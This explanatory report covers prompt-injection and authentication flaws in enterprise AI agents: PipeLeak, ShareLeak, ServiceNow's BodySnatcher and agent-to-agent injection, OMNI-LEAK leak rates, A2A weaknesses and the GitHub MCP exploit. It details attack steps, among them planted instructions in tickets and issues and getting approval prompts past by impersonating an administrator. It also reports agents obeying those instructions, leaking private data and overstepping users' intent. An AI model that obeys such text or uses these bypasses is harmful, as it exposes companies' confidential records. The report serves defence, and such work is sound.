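Zenity's planted text got the agent to send out company names and deal sizes, which a competitor would value more than a list of email addresses. Zenity says it could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach. Nobody had to click anything, and the agent only had to process the lead as usual. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August by repairing the control on outgoing addresses. The pattern recurred twice within a year of the first fix. Outsiders could still plant instructions through the same public form, and each time the researchers found a different way to get the data out.

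### Other agent builders

Capsule found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, and called it ShareLeak. An attacker typed text disguised as a system message into the comment field of a SharePoint form, and Copilot Studio joined it directly to the agent's instructions. The agent then looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to the attacker through Outlook.

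In that test, Microsoft's safety software flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still left. The data-loss prevention software did not react because the agent had sent the email through an Outlook action that the system treated as authorised. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5. When Capsule published, Salesforce had issued neither a catalogue entry nor a public advisory for PipeLeak, so a company that relied on such notices would not have heard of it.

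TechTarget's *News brief* covered ShareLeak under a heading about hackers hitting SharePoint through prompt injection, but the text describes only Capsule's research. None of the reports on ShareLeak, PipeLeak or SalesBleed mentions criminals using these flaws.

Some agents act on incoming text without waiting for an employee. In 2025 Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent used by the consulting firm McKinsey and connected it to a Salesforce test database, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. The researchers emailed the agent instructions, and it replied with dozens of complete customer records, as many as fitted in one message. Zenity emphasized in an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance that no person took part. Microsoft confirmed that this injection no longer works on Copilot Studio. Zenity also warned that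 more than 3,500 public agents were open to similar attacks, but a public agent is not necessarily connected to customer records.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave would not stop an injected prompt from making an agent change records, if the agent has that ability. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which a simple injection made a Copilot Studio agent reveal credit card details and book a trip for $0.

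## BodySnatcher: false callers and ServiceNow's agents

In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, found a flaw in ServiceNow's software that AppOmni named BodySnatcher. It let an outsider send instructions directly to the AI agents of companies that use the software, and the software would treat the outsider as one of the company's own administrators. The outsider needed an administrator's email address but no account or password. In most of the cases so far, an outsider instead planted text and waited for someone else's request to bring it to the model.

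Companies use ServiceNow to run internal services such as IT support. Employees use it to order equipment, report faults or reset passwords, and many companies also keep personal, medical or financial records in it. An administrator can read and change almost everything in their company's installation.

### How outside chatbots reach ServiceNow

As Costello explains in AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, works out what an employee wants and then starts a matching "topic", a workflow that a developer has defined in advance. A topic for resetting passwords can do only what its developer put in it. Many employees would rather ask from Slack or Microsoft Teams than log in to ServiceNow, so ServiceNow built the Virtual Agent API, which lets outside chat programs pass messages to the chatbot.

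All these programs use the same interface. Each request contains an identifier, which ServiceNow uses to find the provider record for that integration. The record determines how to interpret the messages and how to check where they came from. This saves ServiceNow from building a separate endpoint for every chat program, but one badly configured record can let outsiders into an otherwise sound interface.

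ServiceNow has to identify the program that is calling and the employee using it. Many provider records identify the program through message authentication, in which it presents a fixed secret that works like a password. ServiceNow's *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication* (2025) tells a customer's administrator to generate this secret, so each company would normally have its own.

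ServiceNow offers automatic linking to identify the employee. It compares the chat user's email address with those in its user records, and if it finds a match, Virtual Agent acts with that employee's permissions from then on, without showing a login prompt. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* (2025) treats the match as authentication.

That is reasonable if a reliable party supplies the address. In the sample script in ServiceNow's documentation, the address comes from another system's reply, apparently Microsoft's record of the user. An employee who has logged in to Teams cannot type in the finance director's address instead. Knowing an address is not proof of identity, since anyone can find it on a business card. The security of the link therefore depends on Microsoft having checked who the employee is.

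### When the caller is an agent

ServiceNow later extended this arrangement to callers that are agents, using Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for sending tasks between agents from different makers. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, with ServiceNow among the founding organisations, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The first stable version came out in March 2026. In April the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporters, though an organisation can support a standard without using it much.

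*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how an A2A exchange works. An agent that accepts tasks has an agent card, a file that lists its skills, its address and how callers must authenticate. The calling agent reads the card, authenticates and sends a task. The other agent may pause to ask for more information before it returns a result or reports that it has failed or refused. The caller does not see how the other agent does the work. With A2A, a supplier's purchasing agent could ask the manufacturer's assistant about an order without the two companies building a special connection.

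An early version of the A2A specification, published by Google, requires the receiving system to check the credentials on every request against the requirements in its agent card, but the card doesn't have to include any. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards* that authentication is optional in A2A, so an agent can comply with the standard and still be an open endpoint. They looked for agent cards at the standard location on 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid ones. The real number of A2A agents must be higher, because the search would miss any agent whose card is elsewhere or behind a login.

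Agents that do require a login can still be wrong about whom they are serving. Lotfi and colleagues note that each agent in a chain authenticates only to the next one. Suppose a supplier's agent asks a haulage company's agent when an order will be ready, and that agent passes the question to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can check the haulage company's credentials, but A2A gives it no way to verify which supplier originally asked.

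They also found that A2A does not tie a conversation to the caller who started it. One authenticated caller could add tasks to another's conversation and access the information already in it. For a manufacturer that serves two hundred competing suppliers, this could leak one supplier's prices to another unless the developers add the missing check. The researchers analysed the text of the standard with software that uses a language model and did not attack any company's system. Experts confirmed about 73% of the weaknesses the software proposed. The researchers reported the two most serious to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes.

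### One secret and an email address

BodySnatcher relied on two serious mistakes in how ServiceNow had set up new provider records for calling agents, not on any of these gaps in A2A. ServiceNow had added the records as part of Now Assist AI Agents, its application for building and running AI agents. Like many chat integrations, the records used message authentication and automatic linking, and Costello found a mistake in the setup of each feature.

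ServiceNow shipped the new providers with the same secret in every customer's installation, and the secret never changed. Anyone who learned it could use it against any company where those providers were active. Costello called it an attacker's "initial 'entry point'" in an interview with TechInformed. The secret alone did not give the caller an employee's permissions, because Virtual Agent still treated the caller as an unknown outsider.

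A caller who had the secret could get past that limit by putting any employee's email address in the request. ServiceNow then linked the conversation to that employee's account without asking for further proof, even though no messaging platform had verified the address. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would not have stopped the caller, because it protected the login page and the caller never went there. ServiceNow already had a safer way to link accounts. Its documentation describes an option for text-message conversations that requires the user to enter a PIN and a one-time code.

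The secret could at best identify a program, and the email address named a person, but nothing showed that the person was using the program. The manufacturer with the supplier assistant could easily make the same mistake. If it issued one key to all two hundred suppliers and let each state its name in the request, any supplier could ask for another's orders. The manufacturer would be safer issuing each supplier a separate key and having ordinary code identify the supplier from the key, ignoring any name in the message.

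### Why the failures looked minor

At this point AppOmni considered the risk "relatively minimal". The worst Costello could do was have Virtual Agent pass a message to a human support worker under a colleague's name, such as a request to create an account for a contractor. Some companies did not offer that handover. At those that did, the support worker's reply went to a preset address that the attacker did not control, so the attacker, unlike someone who sends an ordinary phishing email, could not answer follow-up questions.

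Costello's assessment changed when he examined the code that handled A2A requests. Now Assist had a separate interface for outside agents, which required callers to log in with a ServiceNow account, and he found no way around that login. After login, the code rewrote each request in Virtual Agent's format and placed it in Virtual Agent's queue, where it started an internal topic that runs AI agents. But the older chatbot interface fed the same queue and accepted requests for that topic from callers who had passed only the two weak checks.

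Customers could not open the internal topic in the tool they normally use to inspect topics, and ServiceNow had hidden the source of a script that contained some of the necessary values. But other scripts could still read those values, so an attacker with administrator access to one installation could print them and reuse them against other companies without any access to their installations.

The same code showed that a caller could run any active agent outside testing if the caller's account had the necessary permissions. According to AppOmni, people generally thought that a company first had to assign the agent to a chat channel and enable Now Assist on that channel. An attacker impersonating an administrator had those permissions and could run an active example agent that nobody in the company had ever used.

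### From a false name to an administrator account

For his demonstration, Costello needed an agent that existed at every company and could do real damage. ServiceNow supplied several example agents with Now Assist, and Costello told The Stack that all customers received the one for managing records when they got ServiceNow's AI features. That agent had a tool that could create a record in any table. Because ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles as records, the tool could create a new user and make that user an administrator.

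He sent a request under an administrator's email address, naming this agent and asking it to create a user account and then give the account the administrator role. He put both steps in one request because the agent's replies went elsewhere, so he could not see the new account's internal identifier. He would have needed it to assign the role in a second request, but the agent already had it from creating the account.

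ServiceNow had configured the tool to require approval for each action, so the agent first sent a request for confirmation. Costello could not see the request, but he could predict it. He waited a few seconds and sent a second message under the same false identity, telling the agent to proceed. He repeated the message when the agent needed approval to assign the role. He then set a password for the new account through the ordinary password-reset page and logged in as an administrator.

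Salesforce also turned to human approval after PipeLeak. That can work against planted text because the request goes to an employee who had no part in the attack. In BodySnatcher, the request went to the attacker, who was running the conversation. Asking for approval only helps against impersonation if the request reaches the real administrator by another route, such as a prompt on their phone.

Costello argues that single sign-on, which makes employees log in to every application through one central account, would not have kept him out of the new account. He says an attacker could also have told the agent to allow direct logins or to create a new interface that needs no login. His published test did not go that far, but it does show that the attacker had an administrator's powers before the new account existed, so blocking logins to that account would have left those powers in place.

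### Whether this was prompt injection

Willing (2026), in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, writes that the attack required no clever prompt injection. Someone might still call it direct prompt injection, because an outsider wrote instructions in plain English and an AI agent carried them out, with a result the company would never have allowed.

Direct prompt injection, however, has to override the operator's instructions, and when a supplier falsely claims to speak for the auditors, the claim works only if the model accepts it. In BodySnatcher, before the agent started work, ordinary software had identified the caller as an administrator and passed that identification to the agent. Administrators are allowed to create accounts, and the agent had no rule against obeying them, so the request did not have to override any instructions.

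A model that could perfectly distinguish authorised from unauthorised instructions would have stopped EchoLeak and ForcedLeak but not BodySnatcher, because all the information the agent had about the caller was consistent with a genuine request. A more cautious agent might have flagged the new administrator's email address as being outside the company, but companies sometimes give contractors such access. The agent made the consequences much worse, but the underlying failure was in authentication, and the attack would also have worked without a language model if the same interface had led to a simple form for creating accounts.

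BodySnatcher also differs from Hardy's compiler, which used the company's authority on a customer's behalf. ServiceNow's agent worked with the permissions of the user it was supposedly serving, much as David C advises. That advice depends on the system having identified the user correctly.

The distinction affects what a company should buy or change. AppOmni ends its article by promoting a product that blocks injection attacks on ServiceNow agents, although the article describes an attack that such a product could easily let through. Costello's first recommendation is more relevant. He advises companies to require multi-factor authentication whenever ServiceNow links an outside user to an account, which he says would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage.

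He is also right that the agent greatly increased the damage. The same secret and email address that had allowed a one-way message to the support desk now gave an outsider control of the installation. Much of that increase came from one example agent with an unusually broad tool. An agent that could only look up the status of a support ticket would have exposed tickets but could not have created an administrator.

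### Disclosure and the evidence on misuse

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow acknowledged the report that day. According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, ServiceNow installed a fix on 30 October on most of the systems it hosts for customers, and provided updates for companies that run the software themselves. It emailed customers and credited Costello, but kept its advisory on a customer-only portal, as The Stack reported.

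The public entry, CVE-2025-12420, appeared on 12 January 2026 in the catalogue of software vulnerabilities run by MITRE (2026). ServiceNow told Costello that it had delayed publication to give customers with their own servers time to update. ServiceNow wrote the entry, which gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and classes it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That label describes the powerful agent better than it describes the failed identity check.

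AppOmni called BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability discovered to date. Nobody can check that ranking, and AppOmni benefits from it because it sells protection for ServiceNow. MITRE's catalogue entry is more restrained and describes an outsider who could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. Costello told TechInformed that "all customers were at risk", which also seems too broad, since the attack needed the Now Assist providers and an active agent. Still, AppOmni says that nearly half of its customers among the hundred largest US companies use Now Assist and Virtual Agent.

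Nobody is known to have used the flaw against a real company. ServiceNow said in January that it was unaware of any such attack, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw that month. However, attacks could have gone unnoticed. Costello told TechInformed that ServiceNow's conversation logs do not show whether someone was impersonating the user. An investigator would have to look for indirect signs, such as an administrator's request from an unfamiliar network address followed by a new account with an outside email address.

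### What the patch left to customers

AppOmni says ServiceNow's fix replaced the providers' credentials, which made the old secret useless, and removed the example agent that could create any record. Those changes stopped the attack as Costello had demonstrated it. Customers on ServiceNow's own servers did not have to do anything. AppOmni does not say whether each customer now has a different secret, or whether ServiceNow stopped the new providers from accepting an email address alone as proof of identity.

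The remaining risk AppOmni describes is in what companies build or configure themselves. A customer can still create a provider that links accounts by email alone, and its developers can build an agent as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. Changing a setting is not enough to turn on multi-factor authentication, because the script that links the accounts must also carry out the check. An administrator who changes only the setting could wrongly believe that the protection is working.

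Costello also recommends that companies review agents before putting them into use and switch off those they no longer need. ServiceNow's management software flags active agents that nobody has used for more than 90 days. That would help companies find forgotten agents, but it does not flag a powerful agent in daily use, so someone also has to check what each agent's tools can do.

ServiceNow's current documentation (2026) describes stricter rules for A2A. An administrator has to allow outside platforms to use the company's agents, and a caller needs a login token or an API key both to read an agent's card and to run the agent. These rules protect the interface built for calling agents, which already required a login in October 2025. A company also has to find out which older interfaces lead to the same agents and what proof of identity those interfaces accept. Separately, CyberScoop reports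 an earlier AppOmni finding that ServiceNow's agents could enlist more powerful ones. ServiceNow said it had designed them to work that way.

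## Agents that pass instructions to other agents

For BodySnatcher, Costello had to impersonate an administrator. He also found a way to misuse ServiceNow's agents with only an ordinary account that could open support tickets. In that attack, which AppOmni published in November 2025, he planted instructions in a ticket. An agent that could only summarise tickets read them and had a more powerful agent carry them out. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, a form of indirect prompt injection in which the agent that reads the planted text passes the work to another agent.

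### How one ServiceNow agent enlists another

Now Assist agents can hand work to each other even if no developer has placed them in the same workflow. ServiceNow calls this agent discovery. One background component manages the task and determines when the task needs another agent, and a second component, the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable one. This works only if the language model supports discovery, the agents belong to the same team, and the agent being sought is marked as discoverable. AppOmni found all three settings in place by default. Both available models supported discovery, and ServiceNow marked each agent as discoverable when a company published it. It also put all agents published to the same chat channel into one team. An administrator who added two agents to a chat panel therefore allowed each to enlist the other, perhaps without realising it.

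Costello tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read and categorised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update tickets and similar records. He then set up an account that could create tickets but not read other people's, and used it to submit a ticket. In the description, he instructed any agent reading the ticket to copy into it the text of another ticket, which the account could not read, before doing its own job. If the agent could not do that, it was to look for other agents that could.

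When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the second agent copied the confidential text into the ticket, where the attacker could read it just by opening their own ticket. The data never left ServiceNow, so a control on outgoing links, images or emails would not have applied. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an account the administrator role and, on an installation that could send email, to email the contents of records to an outside address.

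The two agents had different tools but used the same permissions. By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator. The database's access rules therefore worked correctly when they let the agents open the other ticket, which the attacker could not open. Under the rule David C passes on, the agents' privileges would have dropped to those of the ticket's author once they read the ticket, and the copy would have failed.

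ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. AppOmni does not explain how the protection works or why it failed to detect the injected text. One likely reason is that the instructions, like those in EchoLeak's email, resembled ordinary work requests. AppOmni does not describe any later check that compared the second agent's task with the administrator's request.

### ServiceNow's position and the settings

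ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello told The Hacker News that the finding was alarming because the behavior wasn't a bug. With no fix coming from ServiceNow, customers who want to prevent the attack have to change their own settings.

Supervised execution matters most, because it makes an agent ask the user before it uses a tool. AppOmni says these attacks succeed only when the tools run without supervision, and it recommends supervision for any tool that can send email or read, create, change or delete records. The approval request would go to the administrator, rather than to the attacker as in BodySnatcher, and the administrator has a real chance of noticing that categorising one ticket should not involve copying another. An override, off by default, makes an agent run all its tools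 unsupervised if even one of them is set to run that way. Companies should also check that this override is still off.

The Hacker News may have overstated the risk when it reported that attackers could exploit Now Assist's "default configurations". Agents were discoverable and grouped into shared teams by default, but AppOmni does not say that their tools ran unsupervised by default. ServiceNow's agent for managing records asked for approval at each step when Costello demonstrated BodySnatcher. Some companies may therefore have been exposed only after someone relaxed the approval setting.

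AppOmni also advises companies to split agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. An attacker who plants an instruction could still misuse the agents in that team, but could not use it to enlist any others. Finally, AppOmni recommends continuous monitoring, which it sells. Neither AppOmni nor The Hacker News reports that anyone has used the technique against a real company.

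### OMNI-LEAK: a controlled test

Costello showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it works. Naik, Culligan and colleagues measured this in *OMNI-LEAK* (February 2026), using a similar system they built themselves. An orchestrator, the agent that receives the user's request and divides up the work, directed two other agents, one that turned questions into database queries and one that sent emails. Only the orchestrator had information about both.

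The database had a public table of employees and a private one containing their Social Security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when a user with the right privileges was asking. Otherwise, it could not even detect that the table existed. An attacker without those privileges therefore could not get the numbers by trying to persuade the system directly.

However, the attacker could put text into the department name field of the public table. Naik and colleagues did not specify how the text got there, but suggested that a junior employee who can add records could enter it, or that it could arrive in a customer complaint that software files automatically. The attack began when a privileged user asked something harmless, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent read the planted text, fetched the Social Security numbers and included them in its answer,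 with an instruction to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator passed this on to the email agent, which sent the message. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the attacker's address.

They tested five models with ten attacks, each written once with the names of the private table and its columns and once without them. With five harmless questions, three database sizes and ten repetitions, this made 3,000 runs per model. They also tried a setup without the email agent, in which the planted text told the database agent to copy the private data into the public table, much as Costello's ticket did. The table gives the approximate rates for the medium-sized database, which had 20 rows per table.

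| Model | Emailed out, names known | Emailed out, names unknown | Copied to public table, names known | Copied to public table, names unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 in 4 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 in 17 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 41 |
| o4-mini | None | None | 1 in 59 | 1 in 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | None | 1 in 9 | 1 in 450 |

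Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the data out in its 3,000 runs, and o4-mini did so once, with the smallest database. But Claude Sonnet 4 was far less resistant to an almost identically worded attack that copied the data instead. It often identified the planted text as suspicious in the email version. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training taught it to recognise phishing, of which a strange email address is a common sign, but they did not test this. A company that tested only the email attack would have thought the model was safe.

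A resistant orchestrator also gave little protection when the agents under it were vulnerable. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini running the other agents, the data leaked about once in every 6 to 16 requests. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction and removed the suspicious wording, so the orchestrator received what looked like a reasonable request from another agent. When the two models swapped roles, leaks were rare or absent. This suggests that a company should use its most resistant model for the agent that reads outside text.

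The effect of adding agents on a system's safety varied by model. For GPT-4.1, putting an orchestrator in front of the database agent made leaks roughly three to five times as common when the attacker did not know the table names. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same change made leaks slightly less common. Tests of a single agent are therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a group.

The design resembles real deployments in that companies including Microsoft, Google and ServiceNow offer orchestrators, and the access control is of a kind that a competent developer would add. But all five models date from 2025, the largest table had only 100 rows, and nobody had to approve the emails. All five harmless questions were about departments, and the planted text was in the department field, so the database agent was much more likely to encounter it than in normal use. Naik and colleagues estimate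 that even a leak rate of 1 in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days. That would require every employee to make a suitable request each day, but only privileged users could trigger the leak.

### How authority grows along a chain

Suppose agent A may read support tickets and post replies to them, and agent B may read payroll records. Some tickets are about pay, so the company lets A ask B questions. Before the company had agents, an employee who opened a ticket could see only that ticket. By planting instructions in it, the employee may now be able to reach:

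- every other ticket that A can read
- every payroll record that B will look up for A
- the records and tools of any other agent that B may ask, such as one that makes payments

Suppose one administrator lets agent A read tickets, and another lets A consult agent B, which can read payroll records. Both decisions are sensible, but together they could give people who open tickets access to payroll data through A's replies, which nobody decided to allow. To find the most that a piece of text could reach, a company has to start with the agent that reads it, follow every "may ask" link from there, and add up the permissions of all the agents it finds. Adding a single agent can change the answer for many others. If nine agents in a team can only read records and a tenth can send email, text read by any of the ten might cause an email to be sent.

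B could refuse requests that the ticket's author is not entitled to make, but only if it knows who the author is. Using the permissions of the employee who asked A to handle the ticket doesn't solve this. If that employee works in IT support, B will probably refuse, but the attacker can wait until someone in HR opens the ticket.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar chain in Clawith, open-source software in which companies run several agents. An agent called Morty served every member of a group chat. A private agent called Meeseeks held a memo, marked for management only, about a planned acquisition. Ordinary members could not find or contact Meeseeks, but Morty could message it. The researchers had an automated testing tool pose as an ordinary member and try to get the memo's contents out of Morty in at most five messages.

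Morty refused at first, saying the request would bypass the restriction to management. It kept asking for proof of authorisation, so in the fourth message the tool claimed that the project lead had approved the request on Slack and quoted the supposed approval. Morty accepted this without checking. In the fifth round, Morty asked Meeseeks for the three details the member wanted, but did not say who wanted them or mention the dispute. Meeseeks read the memo, including the warning, and sent back the bid ceiling, the deadline and the name of a contact. Morty posted all three in the group chat.

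Zhou and colleagues describe this as a confused-deputy attack. It was a single run, with the model GLM-4.7 behind both agents, so it can't be used to estimate how often such an attack would work. It does show the problem with relying on the last agent in a chain to protect the data, because Morty had at least some grounds for suspicion but left all of them out of its message to Meeseeks.

### When the hostile agent belongs to someone else

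In all these cases, the agents passing on the instructions belonged to one organisation. With A2A, an outsider may control the other agent. That agent can send follow-up messages, whereas planted text has to work as written.

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment of 2026. The attacker was an AI agent with a valid login to the target's A2A endpoint. It could send tasks over several rounds, but could not run commands or open files on the target's computer. It tried to get the target agent to install a program that would keep running and accept commands directly from the attacker. Once the program was installed, the attacker would no longer need the agent, so later refusals by the model would not stop the attack.

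Han tested three agent products, Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with five models from Chinese companies. Han ran three versions of the attack 20 times each on every combination, for a total of 900 runs. The attacker obtained the decoy files in 27.0% of runs. In 50.1%, the model refused or did only the harmless part of the task. In 13.8%, it began to comply and then stopped, and in 9.1%, it complied fully but the agent software blocked the result.

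With the same models, the attack succeeded in 12% of runs on Hermes Agent, 24% on OpenClaw and 45% on Claude Code. Han attributes much of this difference to how each product labelled the incoming message. Hermes Agent labelled the sender as untrusted, while OpenClaw labelled the message only as having come through A2A. Claude Code, which has no A2A support of its own, added no label. In 100 further runs that varied such labels, including some on tool results and stored memory, Han found that the models were much better at recognising the attack when content was marked as untrusted.

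These percentages do not measure how often a supplier's agent could break into a company. Han chose the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, not to succeed as often as possible. The targets could install and run programs, which an assistant that answers questions about orders has no reason to do. Any caller with a login could request any kind of task. Han left out finer permissions because they would have stopped some attacks before the model had to decide.

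Attackers also do better when they can keep trying. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had one model attack another and change its approach after each reply. The attacks succeeded in at most 1% of cases when only the first round counted, but in 7.9% to 16.8% when the attacker had up to 15 rounds. The attacker improved by adjusting to refusals, as the testing tool did with Morty, and not by wearing the defending model down, since that model started afresh each time. On six of the scenarios, adding a paragraph about where content had come from to the defending model's input reduced successful attacks from 110 in 270 to 70 in 270, which agrees with Han's finding on labels.

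A company's agent may also initiate contact with a hostile agent because it needs a service. Unit 42, a research group at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this over A2A with a financial assistant that delegated work to a malicious research agent. According to eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, the research agent asked harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tool settings and the user's chat history. In another demonstration, hidden instructions made the assistant take an action the user had not authorised. Unit 42 says the same could happen with any protocol that lets agents hold a continuing conversation, and that it is not a flaw in A2A.

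These were demonstrations without success rates, but *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) had tested similar conversations on a larger scale. In its simulations, a personal assistant dealt with a service provider's agent to plan a trip, buy a house or arrange insurance. The provider's agent asked for private details and gave plausible reasons, for instance that knowing someone's retirement plans would help it find a suitable home. Across seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 37% to 88% of attempts to obtain private information succeeded, as did 2% to 60% of attempts to cause an unwanted action or purchase. Privacy may have been harder to protect because the assistant had to share some information to do its job, and so had to judge how much detail the provider needed.

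A hostile agent can act before a conversation starts, because an agent looking for help first reads other agents' cards. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) shows that an attacker can put instructions in a card, which then enter the model's input while it is still choosing which agent to ask. Lotfi and colleagues point out that A2A has no way to verify the skills an agent claims in its card, so an agent could advertise a service it does not provide, collect the confidential data that comes with each task and return invented results. Signing the card would not help, because a signature doesn't show that the claims are true.

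The most recent models have done better in one narrow test. In *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026), a remote agent falsely claimed that an action already had approval and told the model to carry it out. Three GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5 never attempted an action that would change anything in 159 trials with the false claim or 160 without it. Mahapatra warns against treating this as resistance, because the models might not have acted in that set-up regardless of the message. Each trial also allowed only one decision, whereas Morty gave in after several rounds.

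In the main experiment, Mahapatra changed only the heading on a customer record and observed whether the model sent the customer's details to a remote agent. Claude Sonnet 5 sent them in 5 of 40 trials when the record had no heading, and in 37 of 40 when the heading said the record was public and could be shared. GPT-5.6 Terra sent no details in either case. The experiment did not include an attacker, but in many companies the people who can edit a record's text are not the ones who decide whether it may be shared.

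## Connector credentials: the GitHub and Drift cases

The reach of planted instructions depends on the credentials that an agent's connectors hold. For an outside service, that credential is usually a token, a string of characters that software sends with each request instead of a username and password. In May 2025, security researchers got an agent to misuse such a token by planting text for it to read. Three months later, thieves used the tokens of hundreds of companies directly, without involving a model. They had stolen the tokens from the maker of a chat agent.

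### How a connector gets its token

Suppose the manufacturer wants its assistant to read the purchasing department's mailbox. An employee clicks a button to connect the two, logs in to the email service, and sees what access the assistant would get. If the employee agrees, the email service issues a token to the connector, which stores it and attaches it to every later request. This procedure usually follows OAuth, a standard that lets people give software access to an account without sharing their password.

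A token's scope is what its holder may do with it. One token might allow reading mail but not sending it, while another might open only a single folder. The service that issued the token checks the scope in ordinary code on every request, so nothing an attacker writes to the model can extend it. But employees must agree to a scope before they know which tasks will come up, and granting broad access once is easier than returning to the settings each time something fails.

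Most services accept a token from whoever presents it, without asking for a password or a code from a phone, because the employee already gave those when connecting the assistant. Many tokens expire within hours, so connectors often also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for a new token without involving the employee. A thief who copies the refresh token may be able to use the account until someone cancels the connection.

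### What MCP adds

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that developers would not have to write a separate connector for every combination of AI application and outside system. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol's three parts. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. A client inside the host manages the connection to an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools.

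When the client connects, the server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The client passes the model's tool calls to the server, which carries them out in the system it connects to, using whatever credentials it has for that system.

An MCP server can run on the user's own computer, where outsiders normally can't reach it, or on a remote machine that serves many people over the internet. A remote server should check who is calling it, and it must also present credentials to the system behind it. MCP standardises the messages between client and server but leaves much of the rest open. According to Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*, developers decide how a server stores its credentials and how much it may do in the system behind it. They might have the server use each caller's own token, so that callers see only their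 own records, or give it a single powerful account for everyone, as in the simplest version of the supplier assistant.

### A public issue and private repositories

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. In a public repository, anyone with an account can open an issue to report a problem or a pull request to propose a change, and both are public. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read issues, open files and create pull requests. The server works through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so it can also reach their private repositories.

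Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an outsider could exploit this. The Zurich firm, which sells security software for agents, created a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. The researchers then opened an issue on the game's repository. Posing as an admirer who thought the game's author deserved more recognition, they asked for a section about the author based on the author's other repositories.

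The researchers connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, to the account and asked it to look at the game's open issues. It was running Claude 4 Opus, which was then very new. Claude fetched the issues, followed the planted instructions to read the private repositories, and wrote what it found in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the owner's salary, private project names and plan to move to South America.

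The attack needed no image, link or email to get the data out, because GitHub was both the source of the private data and the place where the agent published it. A list of permitted outside addresses would not have stopped it, since the agent contacted only GitHub. Willison observes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one server met all three of his conditions for data theft. A single connector can therefore create the dangerous combination, even though a company might expect it only when two connectors are used together.

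By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers believe developers can avoid the attack by checking each action. That seems right for this example, because a request to open a private repository would look odd to a user who had only asked about issues in a game's public repository. It would look less odd in a long session that moved between several projects.

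In a later test by the security firm OX Security, a hostile MCP server requested a harmless file from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the user approved the request with the always-allow option. That approval also covered the server's next request, for a file of the kind that often contains passwords, and the server got the file without the user being asked again. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic called this the documented behaviour and said the model's ability to spot malicious content was not a security boundary. The test used Haiku 3.5, an old, small model, but the permission setting would work the same way with a newer one.

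Invariant Labs gives no success rate and demonstrated the attack on only one model. Its claim that every agent using the server is affected, whatever the model, therefore goes further than its evidence. Every such agent would receive the planted text and have the access needed to act on it, but some models would refuse. The firm reports no attack on a real company.

### One token for public and private code

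Invariant Labs found no flaw in GitHub's server code and says GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. The attack worked because a single token let the agent read the private repositories and write to the public one. GitHub checked that token at every step and correctly found that the account's owner was allowed to do both. The stranger who wrote the issue could see only the public repository, and David C's rule would have limited the agent to the same access.

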